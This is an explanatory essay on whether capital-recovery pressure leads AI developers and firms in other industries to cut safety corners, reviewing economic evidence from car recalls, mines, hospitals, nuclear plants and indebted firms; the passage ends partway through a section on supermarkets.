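# Does pressure to recover capital push AI developers to cut safety corners?

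## What capital recovery is and how it could affect safety

Capital recovery means earning back the money spent on a long-lived asset, plus the return that investors require. Owners of railways, car factories and nuclear plants have to do it. So do the companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier AI developers) and their suppliers, which have committed trillions of dollars to chips and data centers that lose value within a few years. The worry is that firms with so much to earn back will test their products less, release them sooner or report problems later. AI companies have only a short record on this, but economists and management researchers have studied other industries for longer, mainly cars, medical devices and software. Their findings need some care to interpret.

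### Earning back the price of a machine

Suppose a firm pays $1 million for a machine that will run for five years and then be worth nothing. The purchase is a capital expenditure, or capex, which means spending on an asset that lasts for years rather than on things like wages or electricity. Depreciation is the asset's loss of value over that life, here $200,000 a year if the firm spreads it evenly. The US tax authority's definition, which *Plant Design and Economics for Chemical Engineers* quotes, covers obsolescence as well as wear. Obsolescence matters for computer chips because a chip that still works perfectly loses value when a better one comes out.

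If the machine brought in $200,000 a year after its running costs, the investors would only get their million back. They could have earned a return elsewhere, so they require one from the firm, say 10% a year on whatever it has not yet paid back. IISE's *Z94.7 Engineering Economy*, a glossary for engineers, calls the overall rate a firm pays for shareholders' and lenders' money the "cost of capital". The "hurdle rate" is the return managers must expect from a project before they approve it, and it is at least as high as the cost of capital. One of the glossary's definitions of capital recovery is the original cost of the asset plus interest.

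The equal yearly amount that recovers an asset's price P and earns a yearly return i over a life of n years is P × i(1 + i)ⁿ / ((1 + i)ⁿ − 1). For a $1 million asset with a 10% return and a five-year life, that is $263,797 a year.

| Year | Still to recover at start | Return due (10%) | Price recovered that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $163,797 |
| 2 | $836,203 | $83,620 | $180,177 |
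| 3 | $656,025 | $65,603 | $198,195 |
| 4 | $457,830 | $45,783 | $218,014 |
| 5 | $239,816 | $23,982 | $239,816 |

The amount the machine has to earn each year depends on when it starts earning and how long it lasts. If a better machine makes it worthless after three years, it has to earn $402,115 a year. If it sits idle for the first year and still becomes worthless at the end of the fifth, it has to earn $347,018 in each of the remaining four years, nearly a third more than if it had run for all five.

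### The sunk-cost puzzle

None of this yet gives the firm a reason to skimp on safety. Suppose the machine makes a new product, and one more month of testing would cost the firm $22,000 in lost earnings but save it $30,000, on average, in repairs and lawsuits. The firm should test. If it had paid $2 million for the same machine, it should still test, because those two figures would be the same. The price of the machine is a sunk cost, money that no later decision can get back, so it doesn't affect the comparison. We therefore can't infer from the size of an outlay alone how a rational firm will treat safety.

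In practice, firms often depart from theory. *Market Forces Meet Behavioral Biases* (2006) cites textbooks reporting surveys of US industries in which 69.5% of pricing practices were based on full costs, including fixed costs, and only 12.1% on variable costs, as theory recommends. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) provides the best evidence on large decisions. It examines company takeovers paid for with a fixed number of the buyer's shares. The dollar price of these deals moves with the stock market between signing and closing, so two buyers who agreed to similar deals can end up paying different amounts by luck. Buyers at the upper quartile of these chance cost changes were 8% to 9% less likely to later sell the acquired business than buyers at the lower quartile. Market swings after closing, which did not affect the price paid, had no such effect. The effect of the chance cost changes also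 weakened by 30% to 50% once the chief executive who had made the deal left, which Guenzel interprets as a sign that individual managers' psychology plays a role.

Other results are evidence against a general sunk-cost bias. In an experiment with real incentives, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found that the more people had invested at first, the less likely they were to continue investing. The usual bias appeared only when the choices were hypothetical. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that considering past spending is often rational, because that spending carries information, affects reputation, or has left the firm with less money and time.

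Guenzel's study seems more relevant to large companies, since it observes executives making real decisions, but it measures their reluctance to let go of a business. An executive that reluctant to give up a product might rush it out, or might test it harder to protect it. A nuclear industry case described by the psychologists Arkes and Blumer has a closer link to safety. An executive hoped to get new plants under construction before opponents could challenge their licenses, after which "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, and it is if it relies on money already spent. But the remaining cost can be a sound reason to continue. A half-built plant costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, so stopping it gives up more.

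### Five routes from spending to safety

The same holds more generally. If heavy investment affects how carefully a sensible firm behaves, it has to work through something that still lies ahead of the firm when it decides. There are five main candidates:

- Waiting is expensive, because a plant or product earns nothing while tests go on and an asset that ages fast has only so many weeks in which to earn.
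- Debt comes with payment dates, and a firm that may miss them has less cash for testing and less reason to care about harms that would surface after a bankruptcy.
- Investors may have paid for fast growth, which gives managers a motive to avoid delays and to put off bad news.
- When repair after release is cheap, as with a software update, shipping a flaw costs less and an early release looks better.
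- Rivals may win the customers first.

Cheap repair and rivalry also put pressure on firms that own almost nothing, so finding them in an industry does not show that capital recovery is to blame. They matter here because they can multiply the cost of waiting. A month's delay hurts more, for example, if the customers lost in that month never come back. Each of these routes can also make firms more careful. The owner of an expensive plant has a lot to lose from an accident that shuts it down, and a firm that must return to its lenders every year has reason to keep a clean record.

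### What counts as cutting a safety corner

A firm cuts a safety corner when it tests, safeguards or reports less than it would have without pressure to recover capital. The baseline is what the firm itself would have done, not what the law requires or what the industry does on average. For example, a company that tests for twelve weeks has cut a corner if it would have tested for sixteen without a loan falling due, even if its competitors all test for less time. If a company would have chosen to test for four weeks anyway, it has not cut a corner in this sense, though four weeks may still be reckless.

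This definition depends on what the same firm would have done without the pressure. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate it from other firms or other times. They also need something to measure, which has usually been recalls.

### Why recalls are a poor measure of defects

A defect is a flaw that makes a product less safe or reliable than intended, whether or not anyone has found it. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) defines a recall as an organization's actions, voluntary or legally required, to prevent the use of consumer goods that have a safety defect or break regulations. It illustrates the steps with Toyota's recall of nearly one million Prius cars over faulty wiring. Toyota became aware of the problem in February 2018 and opened an internal investigation, which ended in a decision to recall on August 30. It then notified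 the regulator, the dealers and the owners. Toyota therefore knew of the defect for six months before any recall count included it.

Regulators rarely force firms to recall products. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) classified 21% of the 25,450 recalls it supervised between 1966 and 2021 as ones it had influenced. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, mandated or influenced 0.34% of recalls between 2002 and 2020. Firms therefore have a lot of discretion over whether and when to recall a product. *Product Recall*, a companion review by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, notes that managers who feel threatened, for instance by activists who attack a product's safety, might issue more voluntary recalls or might suppress them to avoid looking incompetent.

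A recall therefore needs three things to go in sequence: a defect, its discovery, and a decision to act. Pressure can affect all of them, and in opposite directions. Take two firms that sell similar products, where each recall deals with one serious defect:

| | Firm A, no pressure | Firm B, under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Serious defects in products sold | 10 | 20 |
| Share of defects the firm discovers | 80% | 40% |
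| Share of discovered defects it recalls | 100% | 50% |
| Recalls | 8 | 4 |
| Defects left in use without a recall | 2 | 16 |

Firm B tested less before release than firm A, so it sold products with twice as many defects. It also searched less thoroughly for defects after release and was more reluctant to recall products when it found them. Anyone who judges safety by the number of recalls will conclude that B is twice as safe as A. If B also takes a year longer to decide on a recall, a study of the first year may find no recalls at B.

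In one real case, General Motors (GM) failed to disclose a deadly ignition-switch defect to NHTSA, the U.S. auto safety regulator, from the spring of 2012 until February 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's public notice about the criminal case, *United States v. General Motors Company*. GM then recalled 2.6 million cars. Several investigations, including GM's own, concluded that it should have recalled the cars years earlier, according to Bangor Daily News' *Record number of vehicles recalled in US last year* (2015). Fortune (2016) reported 124 deaths linked to the switch.

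The scandal also shows that recall counts can rise because of increased attention, even if cars have not become more dangerous. US recalls went from 22.1 million vehicles in 2013 to 63.95 million in 2014, according to Automotive Fleet's *Nearly 64M Recalls in 2014 Sets Record* (2015). Jake Fisher, head of auto testing at the magazine Consumer Reports, said in GBH's *Massive recalls give the auto industry an unwanted record* (2014) that cars were safer than ever and that the recalls reflected more scrutiny. A former Nissan engineer pointed to shared suppliers, whose faulty parts now ended up in many brands at once. That fits the smaller rise in separate recall campaigns, from 632 to 803. The safety advocate Sean Kane blamed years of neglect by carmakers and regulators. These explanations are compatible, since a wave of recalls can reflect both closer scrutiny now and defects that firms knew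 about but did not address in earlier years.

Some recalls involve no danger, such as Volkswagen's recall of Jettas with mismatched identification numbers. Recall counts can also miss problems that manufacturers fix through software updates. In 2021 Tesla changed its Autopilot driving software over the internet without telling NHTSA, which replied that the law requires a manufacturer to notify it and start a recall. Deaths, injuries and the time between discovery and recall are often better measures, though injury reports can also arrive late, as they do for medical devices.

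### How to read the studies

If researchers found that carmakers with more debt have more recalls, that correlation could have several explanations. Debt may have led the firms to test less, recalls may have drained their cash and forced them to borrow, or old factories may have caused both.

A natural experiment, in which an outside event puts pressure on some firms and not others almost at random, helps to separate such explanations. The market swings in Guenzel's takeovers are one example. Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes the best-known one, by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, they compared employment in its fast-food restaurants with employment just across the border in Pennsylvania, where the wage had not risen. They found that the increase had no effect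 on the number of employees, contrary to what most economists expected.

Card and Krueger's method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same period. For example, if a credit crunch affects some carmakers and their defects rise from 20 to 26 per thousand cars, while defects at unaffected carmakers rise from 10 to 14, the estimated effect of the crunch is 6 minus 4, or 2 defects per thousand cars. Without the comparison group, the estimate would be 6.

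This method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the crunch. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) states this as the method's core assumption. Nobody can check it directly, and whether it holds can depend on whether change is measured in absolute or percentage terms, an objection raised in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025). In the carmaker example, defects at the unaffected firms rose by 40%. If defects at the squeezed firms would also have risen by 40%, they would have reached 28, and the crunch *lowered* them by 2. This problem is smaller when the groups start from similar levels, which is one thing to look for in a study of this kind.

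Many studies of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a product had a recall, report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. A value of 1 means no association. People often misread the odds ratio as a ratio of risks. In one malaria study, 73.8% of feverish people who were offered a subsidized test took one, compared with 51% of those who were not offered it. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives a risk ratio of 1.45 and an odds ratio of 2.7 for these results. The two ratios are nearly equal when the event is rare. For risks of 2% and 1%, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, add that such ratios do not show the starting risk, so a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% looks the same as one from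 45% to 90%.

Even a clean natural experiment can reveal an effect only for those whose behavior the event changed, as the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens showed. A credit crunch can show what happens to safety at carmakers that run short of money, but the result is at most weak evidence about a company with plenty of cash and impatient shareholders.

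## The cost of waiting and of running a plant at full capacity

A company with plenty of cash and no debt can still have reason to release a product quickly. A finished product earns nothing while it is being tested, and the equipment meant to make it may sit idle. The company weighs that loss against what it gains from looking for more defects when it decides whether to keep testing.

### When a firm stops testing

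Suppose a firm has a new product ready and decides every Monday whether to release it or test it for another week. The extra week will probably turn up some defects that would otherwise have hurt customers. The firm would have paid for only part of that harm, through repairs, lawsuits and lost sales. Injured customers, their insurers and bystanders would have borne the rest. So a firm that cares only about profit tests for another week as long as

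s × H > D

Here H is the expected harm that the week of testing avoids, which is smaller if the firm can cheaply repair the product after release. The term s is the share of that harm the firm would pay for, and D is the delay cost, or what the firm loses by releasing a week later.

Testing tends to find the obvious problems first, so H falls from week to week. In this example it halves each week, and the firm pays for 40% of the harm:

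| Week of testing | Harm avoided (H) | Firm's share (s × H) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $12,500 | $5,000 |
| 5 | $6,250 | $2,500 |

The firm tests for three weeks if a week's delay costs $8,000, but for only two if it costs $15,000. In the second case, skipping the third week saves the firm $15,000 in delay costs and makes it pay for $10,000 more harm, so it ends up $5,000 better off. Everyone else bears another $15,000 of harm.

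A firm that had to pay for all the harm would test for four weeks at the lower delay cost and three at the higher one. Full liability therefore lengthens testing, but a higher delay cost still shortens it. Some shortening is justified, since customers also lose something when a useful product arrives late.

How much a higher delay cost shortens testing depends on how quickly H falls. Doubling the delay cost shortens testing by about a week if H halves every week, but by six or seven weeks if H falls by only 10% a week. Products whose defects are found slowly are therefore the most exposed to this pressure.

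### What a week of delay costs

Delay cost has three parts:

- The extra profit from the new product, meaning what it would earn that week beyond its running costs and beyond what the equipment could earn doing something else.
- The rental value of capacity left idle, meaning what a week of the equipment's time is worth, for instance to another firm that would pay to use it.
- The future profit from customers who buy from a rival during that week and never come back.

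The $1 million machine from the earlier example has to earn about $5,000 a week. If another firm would pay $5,000 to use it for a week, and the new product would bring in $7,000 a week after running costs, the product earns $2,000 more than renting the machine out. If the firm also expects to lose $1,000 of future profit from departing customers, a week's delay costs $8,000 when the machine stands idle.

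If the machine can keep making an older product and earn its usual $5,000, the idle-capacity term is zero and the delay cost falls to $3,000. The firm in the example above would test for four weeks instead of three. AI developers may often be in the same position, since their chips can run an existing model while a new one is being tested.

This calculation includes the machine's current rental value but not its purchase price, which is a sunk cost. If a shortage of these machines raised the rental value to $12,000 a week, an idle week would cost $12,000 even to a firm that got the machine for free.

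Buyers expect a machine's earnings to cover its price, so expensive machines usually have a high rental value. That value can fall after the purchase. If a building boom ends in a glut, the equipment rents for little even though its owners still have large sums to recover. They lose less by leaving it idle, so they have less reason to rush on that account, though their debts may give them another reason.

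The cost of a delay also depends on whether the earnings are lost or only postponed. If a machine wears out through use, starting it a week late lets it run a week longer at the end, so the owner loses little more than a week's interest. But if it will be obsolete by a certain date, the owner never recovers that week's earnings.

Delay can be expensive even when a company has not bought the equipment it uses. BP was leasing the Deepwater Horizon rig from Transocean to drill the Macondo well, which blew out in 2010. The lease cost about $500,000 a day, according to a congressional committee quoted in Oil Change International's *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions*. An extra day of checks therefore cost BP at least that much. A national commission found that many of the decisions that raised the risk of a blowout clearly saved the companies time and money, whether or not that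 was the purpose, according to University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011). This is weak evidence about how often such pressure leads to accidents, because investigators who start from a disaster will usually find some time-saving decisions, and nobody counted similar decisions at wells that never blew out.

### What happens in mines when metal prices rise

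A better test would change the value of a firm's output without changing what it paid for its equipment. Changes in world metal prices do this for mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combines quarterly prices for 16 metal commodities with the safety records of US mines from 1983 to 2015. US mines are too small to affect world prices, so their own decisions don't cause the price changes. When the price of gold rises, what a mine paid for an existing shaft stays the same, but an hour of safety training means giving up more revenue.

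After the price of its metal rose 1%, a mine increased its total working hours by 0.33% in the next quarter. Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose 0.15%. Inspectors also found 0.13% more violations of safety and health rules, and violations they judged negligent or willful rose 0.05%. These effects are modest. If the same relationship held for large price changes, a 50% price rise would raise the rate of injuries and illnesses by about 6%.

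Some of those injuries may be due mostly to unstable ground rather than carelessness, because a higher price makes it worth digging in dangerous places that miners previously left alone. But the additional violations suggest that mines also took fewer precautions. Pay schemes are an unlikely explanation, since most miners earned an hourly wage that did not depend on metal prices.

Higher prices also bring in cash, which a mine could spend on safer equipment. To separate the two effects, Charles and colleagues looked at mines whose owner also had mines producing other metals. When the price of one of those other metals rises, the owner has more money to spend across its mines, but an hour of work at the first mine is worth the same as before. Injuries at the first mine fell when this happened, so extra cash made mines safer. When the price of a mine's own metal rose, the added danger from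 the higher value of working time outweighed that benefit.

Coal mining provides evidence on the other side of the release condition, the harm the firm expects to pay for. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues treated a disaster at a nearby mine as a shock that raises the expected cost of future accidents. In the second year after a disaster, productivity at mines in the same state was 11% lower and accident rates were 18% to 80% lower. Using published values for lives and injuries, they estimated that the lost output was worth 2.51 times the gain in safety. Safety competed with production in these mines, and owners chose more safety when they expected accidents to cost more.

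### Overtime in car factories

A carmaker faces a similar choice every day on the assembly line. If it can sell every car it builds, stopping the line to look into a badly fitting part means losing sales of the cars it would have built in the meantime. Strong demand also raises capacity utilization, which is output as a share of what a plant is designed to produce. Utilization can exceed 100% when workers do overtime or the plant hires a temporary extra shift.

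Shah, Ball and Netessine (2017), in *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, linked production data from North American assembly lines to federal recall records. The data covered 32 plants and 80 models built from 2000 to 2006 by Chrysler, Ford, General Motors, Honda, Mazda, Mitsubishi and Toyota, according to Indiana University's *Overtime and adding options led to auto recalls costing $167 million* (2016). Cars from plants running above 100% of capacity had more than eight additional recalls for manufacturing faults, which the researchers estimated cost $167 million. Ball described this as an increase of more than 300%. The researchers suggested that tired workers assemble and inspect cars less well, and that temporary staff are less familiar with the work.

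Product variety was also linked to recalls. Four more factory-installed options on a car were associated with two more recalls. Building several models on the same line was associated with more recalls only when utilization was also high. Workers who keep switching between tasks presumably need some spare time to get them right.

The dollar figures are harder to trust than the recall counts. A cost of $167 million for about eight recalls is roughly $20 million per recall, but Indiana University reports that the researchers assumed an average of $200 per car and 10,000 cars per recall, which is $2 million per recall.

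In INSEAD Knowledge's *Avoiding the Damage of Product Recalls*, Netessine writes that plants ran well up to 98% of capacity, but recalls rose significantly beyond that point. Overall, each 5% increase in utilization was associated with 13.6% more recalls for manufacturing faults and 9.8% more for design faults. Netessine also writes that moving from a multi-model plant to a single-model one can cut recalls by as much as 74%. This is hard to reconcile with the published finding that the number of models made no difference by itself.

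The result for design faults gives some reason to doubt the main finding. Overtime on the assembly line can't make a car's design worse, since engineers finished the design earlier. Netessine's explanation is that workers on a busy line have less time to notice design faults, and a case study of a plant shared by Toyota and General Motors did describe workers forcing poorly designed parts together to keep up. But we would also expect this pattern if the models built on overtime were simply more prone to recalls of every kind.

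Recall counts may overstate the harm from overtime, because carmakers did not choose at random which plants would run it. A plant often runs overtime because its car is selling well, and a car that sells well may be newly launched or have more owners to notice and report a fault. The counts could also understate the harm if busy plants investigate complaints less thoroughly.

Hospitals provide better evidence that safety can hold steady and then drop suddenly as spare capacity runs out. In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) studied 82,280 seriously ill patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals. They accounted for busy wards sending healthier patients home early, which makes the remaining patients look worse off. Occupancy had no discernible effect on deaths until it reached about 92.5%, above which deaths rose quickly. Among the 17% of patients who experienced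 occupancy above this level in their first week, the high occupancy accounted for one in seven deaths.

They attribute this to a hospital's buffers. It can fill spare beds, bring in temporary staff and cancel planned operations, and its doctors and nurses can work harder for a while. Once those buffers run out, staff start to cut corners even with very sick patients and make more mistakes under stress. A hospital that looks safe at 85% occupancy may therefore be much closer to trouble than its death rate indicates.

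When a firm decides how much capacity to buy, a high price gives it a reason to build a smaller factory and meet peaks in demand with overtime. US carmakers were doing this in 2016, according to Indiana University. High capital costs can then reduce safety years later by leaving a plant with no slack, even if managers correctly ignore sunk costs after the purchase. More slack doesn't have to mean more idle staff. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that hospitals could get the same reduction in deaths 43% more cheaply by staffing extra beds only when they needed them.

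### Why nuclear plants ran harder without becoming less safe

Evidence from US nuclear plants suggests otherwise. Most of these plants used to belong to utilities whose prices were set by regulators. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) points out that a firm regulated this way can earn a return on "prudently invested" capital regardless of how efficiently it operates. An idle reactor therefore cost its owner little. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011), a summary of work by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, reports that each additional hour of operation was worth about $120,000 in profit for a typical plant. The sales thus made idle time much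 more expensive for the owner without changing the reactors themselves.

The new owners ran the reactors more. Davis and Wolfram found that operating efficiency rose by 10 percentage points, mainly because the reactors spent fewer days out of service. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, replicated the increase in output with more years of data. Owners evidently responded to the value of electricity too, since an earlier draft, Karney (2012), found that reactors selling at market prices were less likely to run below full power on the hottest days, when electricity is most valuable.

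Some policymakers had feared that companies buying nuclear reactors from utilities would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used a difference-in-differences comparison of reactors that utilities sold and those they kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. In a London School of Economics blog post, Hausman (2014) reported that four measures improved at the sold plants: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare.

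The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in a comment in the same journal. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that it got worse, even though the reactors were running more. However, a small decline would be hard to detect in data like these.

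Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe event can shut a reactor down for a long time, and a shutdown is very expensive for an owner who sells at market prices. The argument is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a maintenance job takes a reactor out of service for t weeks and costs c in wages and parts. It lowers the chance of a forced shutdown lasting T weeks by p. If a week of operation earns v, then the job pays for itself when

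p × T × v > t × v + c

At $120,000 an hour, v, the value of a week of operation, is about $20 million. Suppose a maintenance job shuts the plant for one week, costs $5 million, and removes a 20% chance of a ten-week shutdown. Including the lost week, the job costs $25 million. It saves an average of two weeks of operation, worth $40 million, so the owner should do it. If v were only $2 million, the job would cost $7 million and save $4 million, and the owner would skip it. In this case, a higher cost of idle time leads to more maintenance.

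The result reverses if accidents cause only short stoppages. If the forced shutdown would last three weeks instead of ten, the job saves 0.6 weeks of operation on average but takes a full week. It then loses money at any value of v, and more as v rises, so only the other costs of an accident could justify it.

This probably explains much of the difference between reactors and cars. A faulty car usually leaves the factory before anyone notices the problem, and a recall months or years later doesn't have to stop the assembly line. The carmaker pays for repairs and loses some sales but little production. Most mining injuries probably don't close a mine for long either.

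The incentive at nuclear plants also depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants, and Hausman stresses that the result might not hold under weaker rules. The safety measures also provide little direct evidence about the risk of a catastrophe, where limited liability means the owner would not pay for all the damage. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has few future profits to protect, so a forced shutdown is much less of a threat, and Hausman warns that such an owner might forgo some repairs.

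## How debt and financial distress affect product failures

A firm that sells to the same customers year after year has future profits to protect, as does a reactor owner who expects to run the plant for decades. This can lead the firm to keep its products good even where no regulator is watching. Debt can weaken that incentive, because the firm must repay lenders on a fixed date, while the customers it would lose by lowering quality only leave later.

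### The threat of losing customers

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market with no courts or regulators at all. Buyers can't judge a product before they pay for it, but afterwards they all tell each other how good it was. A firm that sells bad goods at the price of good ones therefore gets away with it once and then loses every customer. It has to compare one year of high profit with a smaller profit that would have continued forever. If r is the yearly return the firm requires, honesty pays when

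cheating profit / honest profit < (1 + r) / r

At a required return of 10%, a firm that earns $1 million a year honestly would cheat only if a single year of cheating brought in more than $11 million. At 25%, the threshold falls to $5 million. So a firm whose investors demand high returns has less reason to protect its reputation, even if it has no debt.

If competition pushes prices down to cost, an honest firm has no future profits to lose by cheating on quality, so every firm cheats. Buyers who want good products must therefore pay more than the products cost to make, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money". Those profits attract new firms, which compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, advertising or a carpet cut to fit one store. This spending leaves firms with only a normal return, but a firm that cheats and drives customers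 away still loses the value of those investments.

Specialized equipment also gives a firm something to lose if it sells bad goods. Suppose a firm pays $1 million for a machine whose future earnings are worth about that much today. If its customers left, the firm could resell the machine for only $300,000, a loss of $700,000, so it wouldn't sell bad goods for a one-time gain of $500,000. If the machine were a standard model that resold for $900,000, the loss would be only $100,000, and selling bad goods would be profitable. Long supplier contracts that are hard to get out of have the same effect as specialized equipment. By this logic, AI chips that other companies would happily rent are a weaker guarantee of quality than a plant that can make only one product.

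So large sunk investments can favor safety. This is consistent with the sunk-cost principle because the firm is protecting future earnings, not the money it spent. But this incentive is weakest when the firm is struggling to recover what it paid. If a glut cut the machine's future earnings to $400,000 and its resale price to $200,000, the firm would risk only the $200,000 difference by driving customers away, and the $500,000 gain would tempt it again.

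The argument also works only if customers find out about bad quality before they buy again. That is a reasonable assumption for hamburgers, one of Klein and Leffler's examples, but not for a car part that fails after eight years. Customers may also have little reason to stop buying a product that harms only bystanders.

The restraint also disappears if a firm is about to close, since it has no future sales to lose. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knew the closing date, customers would refuse to pay for good quality in the last year, which would leave the firm nothing to protect in the year before, and so on back to the start. They argue that reputation can still restrain the firm if customers don't know the date. But the managers of a firm near bankruptcy may foresee the closure before its customers do.

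### Whether shareholders pay for recalls

If customers do leave after a recall, shareholders should lose more than the recall costs. Economists test this by comparing the change in a company's share price with the rest of the market's around the day of the announcement. Suppose shares in a carmaker worth $10 billion fall 1% more than the market's movement would predict, a loss of $100 million. If the repairs will cost $20 million, the other $80 million is roughly what investors expect to lose through lost sales, lawsuits and other losses.

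The economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman applied this method to drug and car recalls in 1985. They concluded that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recalls, and that competitors' shares fell too. George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly reexamined the car recalls in 1988, corrected problems they saw in the data, and found little evidence of significant losses.

If Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly are right, the typical car recall drives away few customers, and fear of a recall is a weak reason to build cars carefully. Their result is weaker evidence about rare, deadly defects, since most recalls are for something minor. Share prices also respond only to news, so if newspapers had reported the accidents for months, investors may have marked the shares down long before the recall. The re-examination did not overturn the drug results, and pharmaceutical companies may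 well have more to fear from a recall than carmakers do.

### How debt changes the choice

Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can make it harder for a firm to credibly promise good quality. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a firm will sell goods this year and next year. Good quality costs it an extra $3 million this year, and customers learn the quality only after they have paid.

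| | Good quality | Poor quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of this year | $6 million | $9 million |
| Profit next year | $5 million | $1 million |
| Total (ignoring interest) | $11 million | $10 million |

Without debt, the owners choose good quality. But suppose the firm owes $8 million at the end of this year and nobody will lend it more. If it makes good products, it will have only $6 million by then, so it will default and the owners will lose everything. If it makes poor products, it will pay the $8 million, keep $1 million and earn another $1 million next year. Poor quality leaves the owners $2 million better off, though it makes the business as a whole worth $1 million less.

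A lender who could check the product's quality would solve this problem by lending the firm $2 million against next year's $5 million. The owners would then choose good quality and end up with $3 million. But lenders often can't judge a product any better than customers can, and they are especially reluctant to trust a firm that is short of cash.

The due date matters as much as the amount. If the $8 million were due a year later and the loan contract required the firm to keep its cash until then, the owners would choose good quality, which would leave them $3 million instead of $2 million. If they could first pay themselves this year's cash as a dividend, they would choose poor quality, because they would take out $9 million instead of $6 million and the lenders would bear the resulting loss.

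Customers who know about the debt will expect poor quality and pay less. The debt then reduces the firm's value, which gives owners a reason to borrow less.

Maksimovic and Titman also identified an exception, in which debt may support good quality at firms whose assets would sell for a lot if the business closed. Debt could do this by keeping the owners in business. Suppose a firm could sell its equipment for $6 million after this year, or carry on with its reputation intact and have an equal chance of bringing in $10 million or nothing, which averages $5 million. Owners without debt would sell, so they have no reason to protect the firm's reputation. If they owe $6 million due the following year, selling leaves them with nothing, but carrying on leaves them $4 million half of the time. They would then rather carry on, which gives them a reason to keep quality high so that customers return.

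Bankruptcy can also reduce how much of the harm a firm expects to pay for. In the earlier release example, a third week of testing cost the firm $8,000 in delay and saved it $10,000 in claims for harm. If the firm has a 30% chance of going bankrupt and escaping those claims before they arrive, the third week saves it only $7,000 on average, so it stops testing after two weeks. Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Unlike the cash shortage in the two-year example, this problem can affect a firm that has plenty of money for testing today.

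### Recalls at indebted firms

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more leverage (more debt relative to their assets) were more likely to have a product recall. So were firms more likely to fall into financial distress (being unable to meet their payments). These firms also had more recalls, and more severe ones.

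Since that correlation alone doesn't show that debt was the cause, Kini and colleagues also studied two events outside any one firm's control that reduced cash flow across whole industries. Weak finances were still linked to recalls in these tests.

They also compared firms by how much debt they had due at the start of the financial crisis in 2007. Firms with more debt due were more likely to have recalls, and had more of them. A firm that took out a five-year loan in 2003 had to repay or replace it in 2008, when banks were reluctant to lend, while a firm that took out an eight-year loan that year could wait until 2011. Neither could have known in 2003 how much this would matter. The situation is close to the two-year example, where the debt caused harm because it fell due when the firm could not replace it. The comparison isn't perfect, because lenders tend to give riskier firms shorter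 loans, so the firms with a lot of debt due may have been weaker from the start.

Firms under pressure may also find and recall fewer of their defects, so defects may have increased more than recalls did, unless regulators and lawyers watch struggling firms more closely. Many products recalled early in the crisis must have left the factory before it began, so weaker quality control during the crisis can't explain those recalls.

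Debt may not always have this effect. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures* compares China and the United States and finds that more leverage is associated with more product failures where lenders can strictly enforce their claims, but with fewer where enforcement is weak. This makes sense if the harm comes from having to pay on time. In the two-year example, a firm that could delay paying its lenders for a year would not need to cut quality. But the two countries also differ in how readily firms and regulators recall products, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the test based on the crisis.

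### Supermarkets, airlines and workplace injuries

Researchers can observe quality in supermarkets without relying on the firm to report it. US government surveyors visit stores every month to record prices for the consumer price index, and they can't record a price for something that isn't on the shelf. Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty?*, used these records to track how often stores ran out of goods. Heavily indebted stores ran out 8% to 9% more often, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5*. Matsa interprets this as a sign that they were saving cash to pay their lenders.

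Safeway borrowed heavily in 1986, and its inventory fell by $75 million within two years. The reduction saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimated that it cut long-run profits by about $68 million. Kellogg Insight describes the loss as more than three times the saving. If the $68 million is a total, however, four years of savings would more than cover it, so the example doesn't clearly show that Safeway hurt itself. The stockout figures are more informative, though empty shelves inconvenience shoppers rather than endanger them, and the supermarkets chose how much to borrow.

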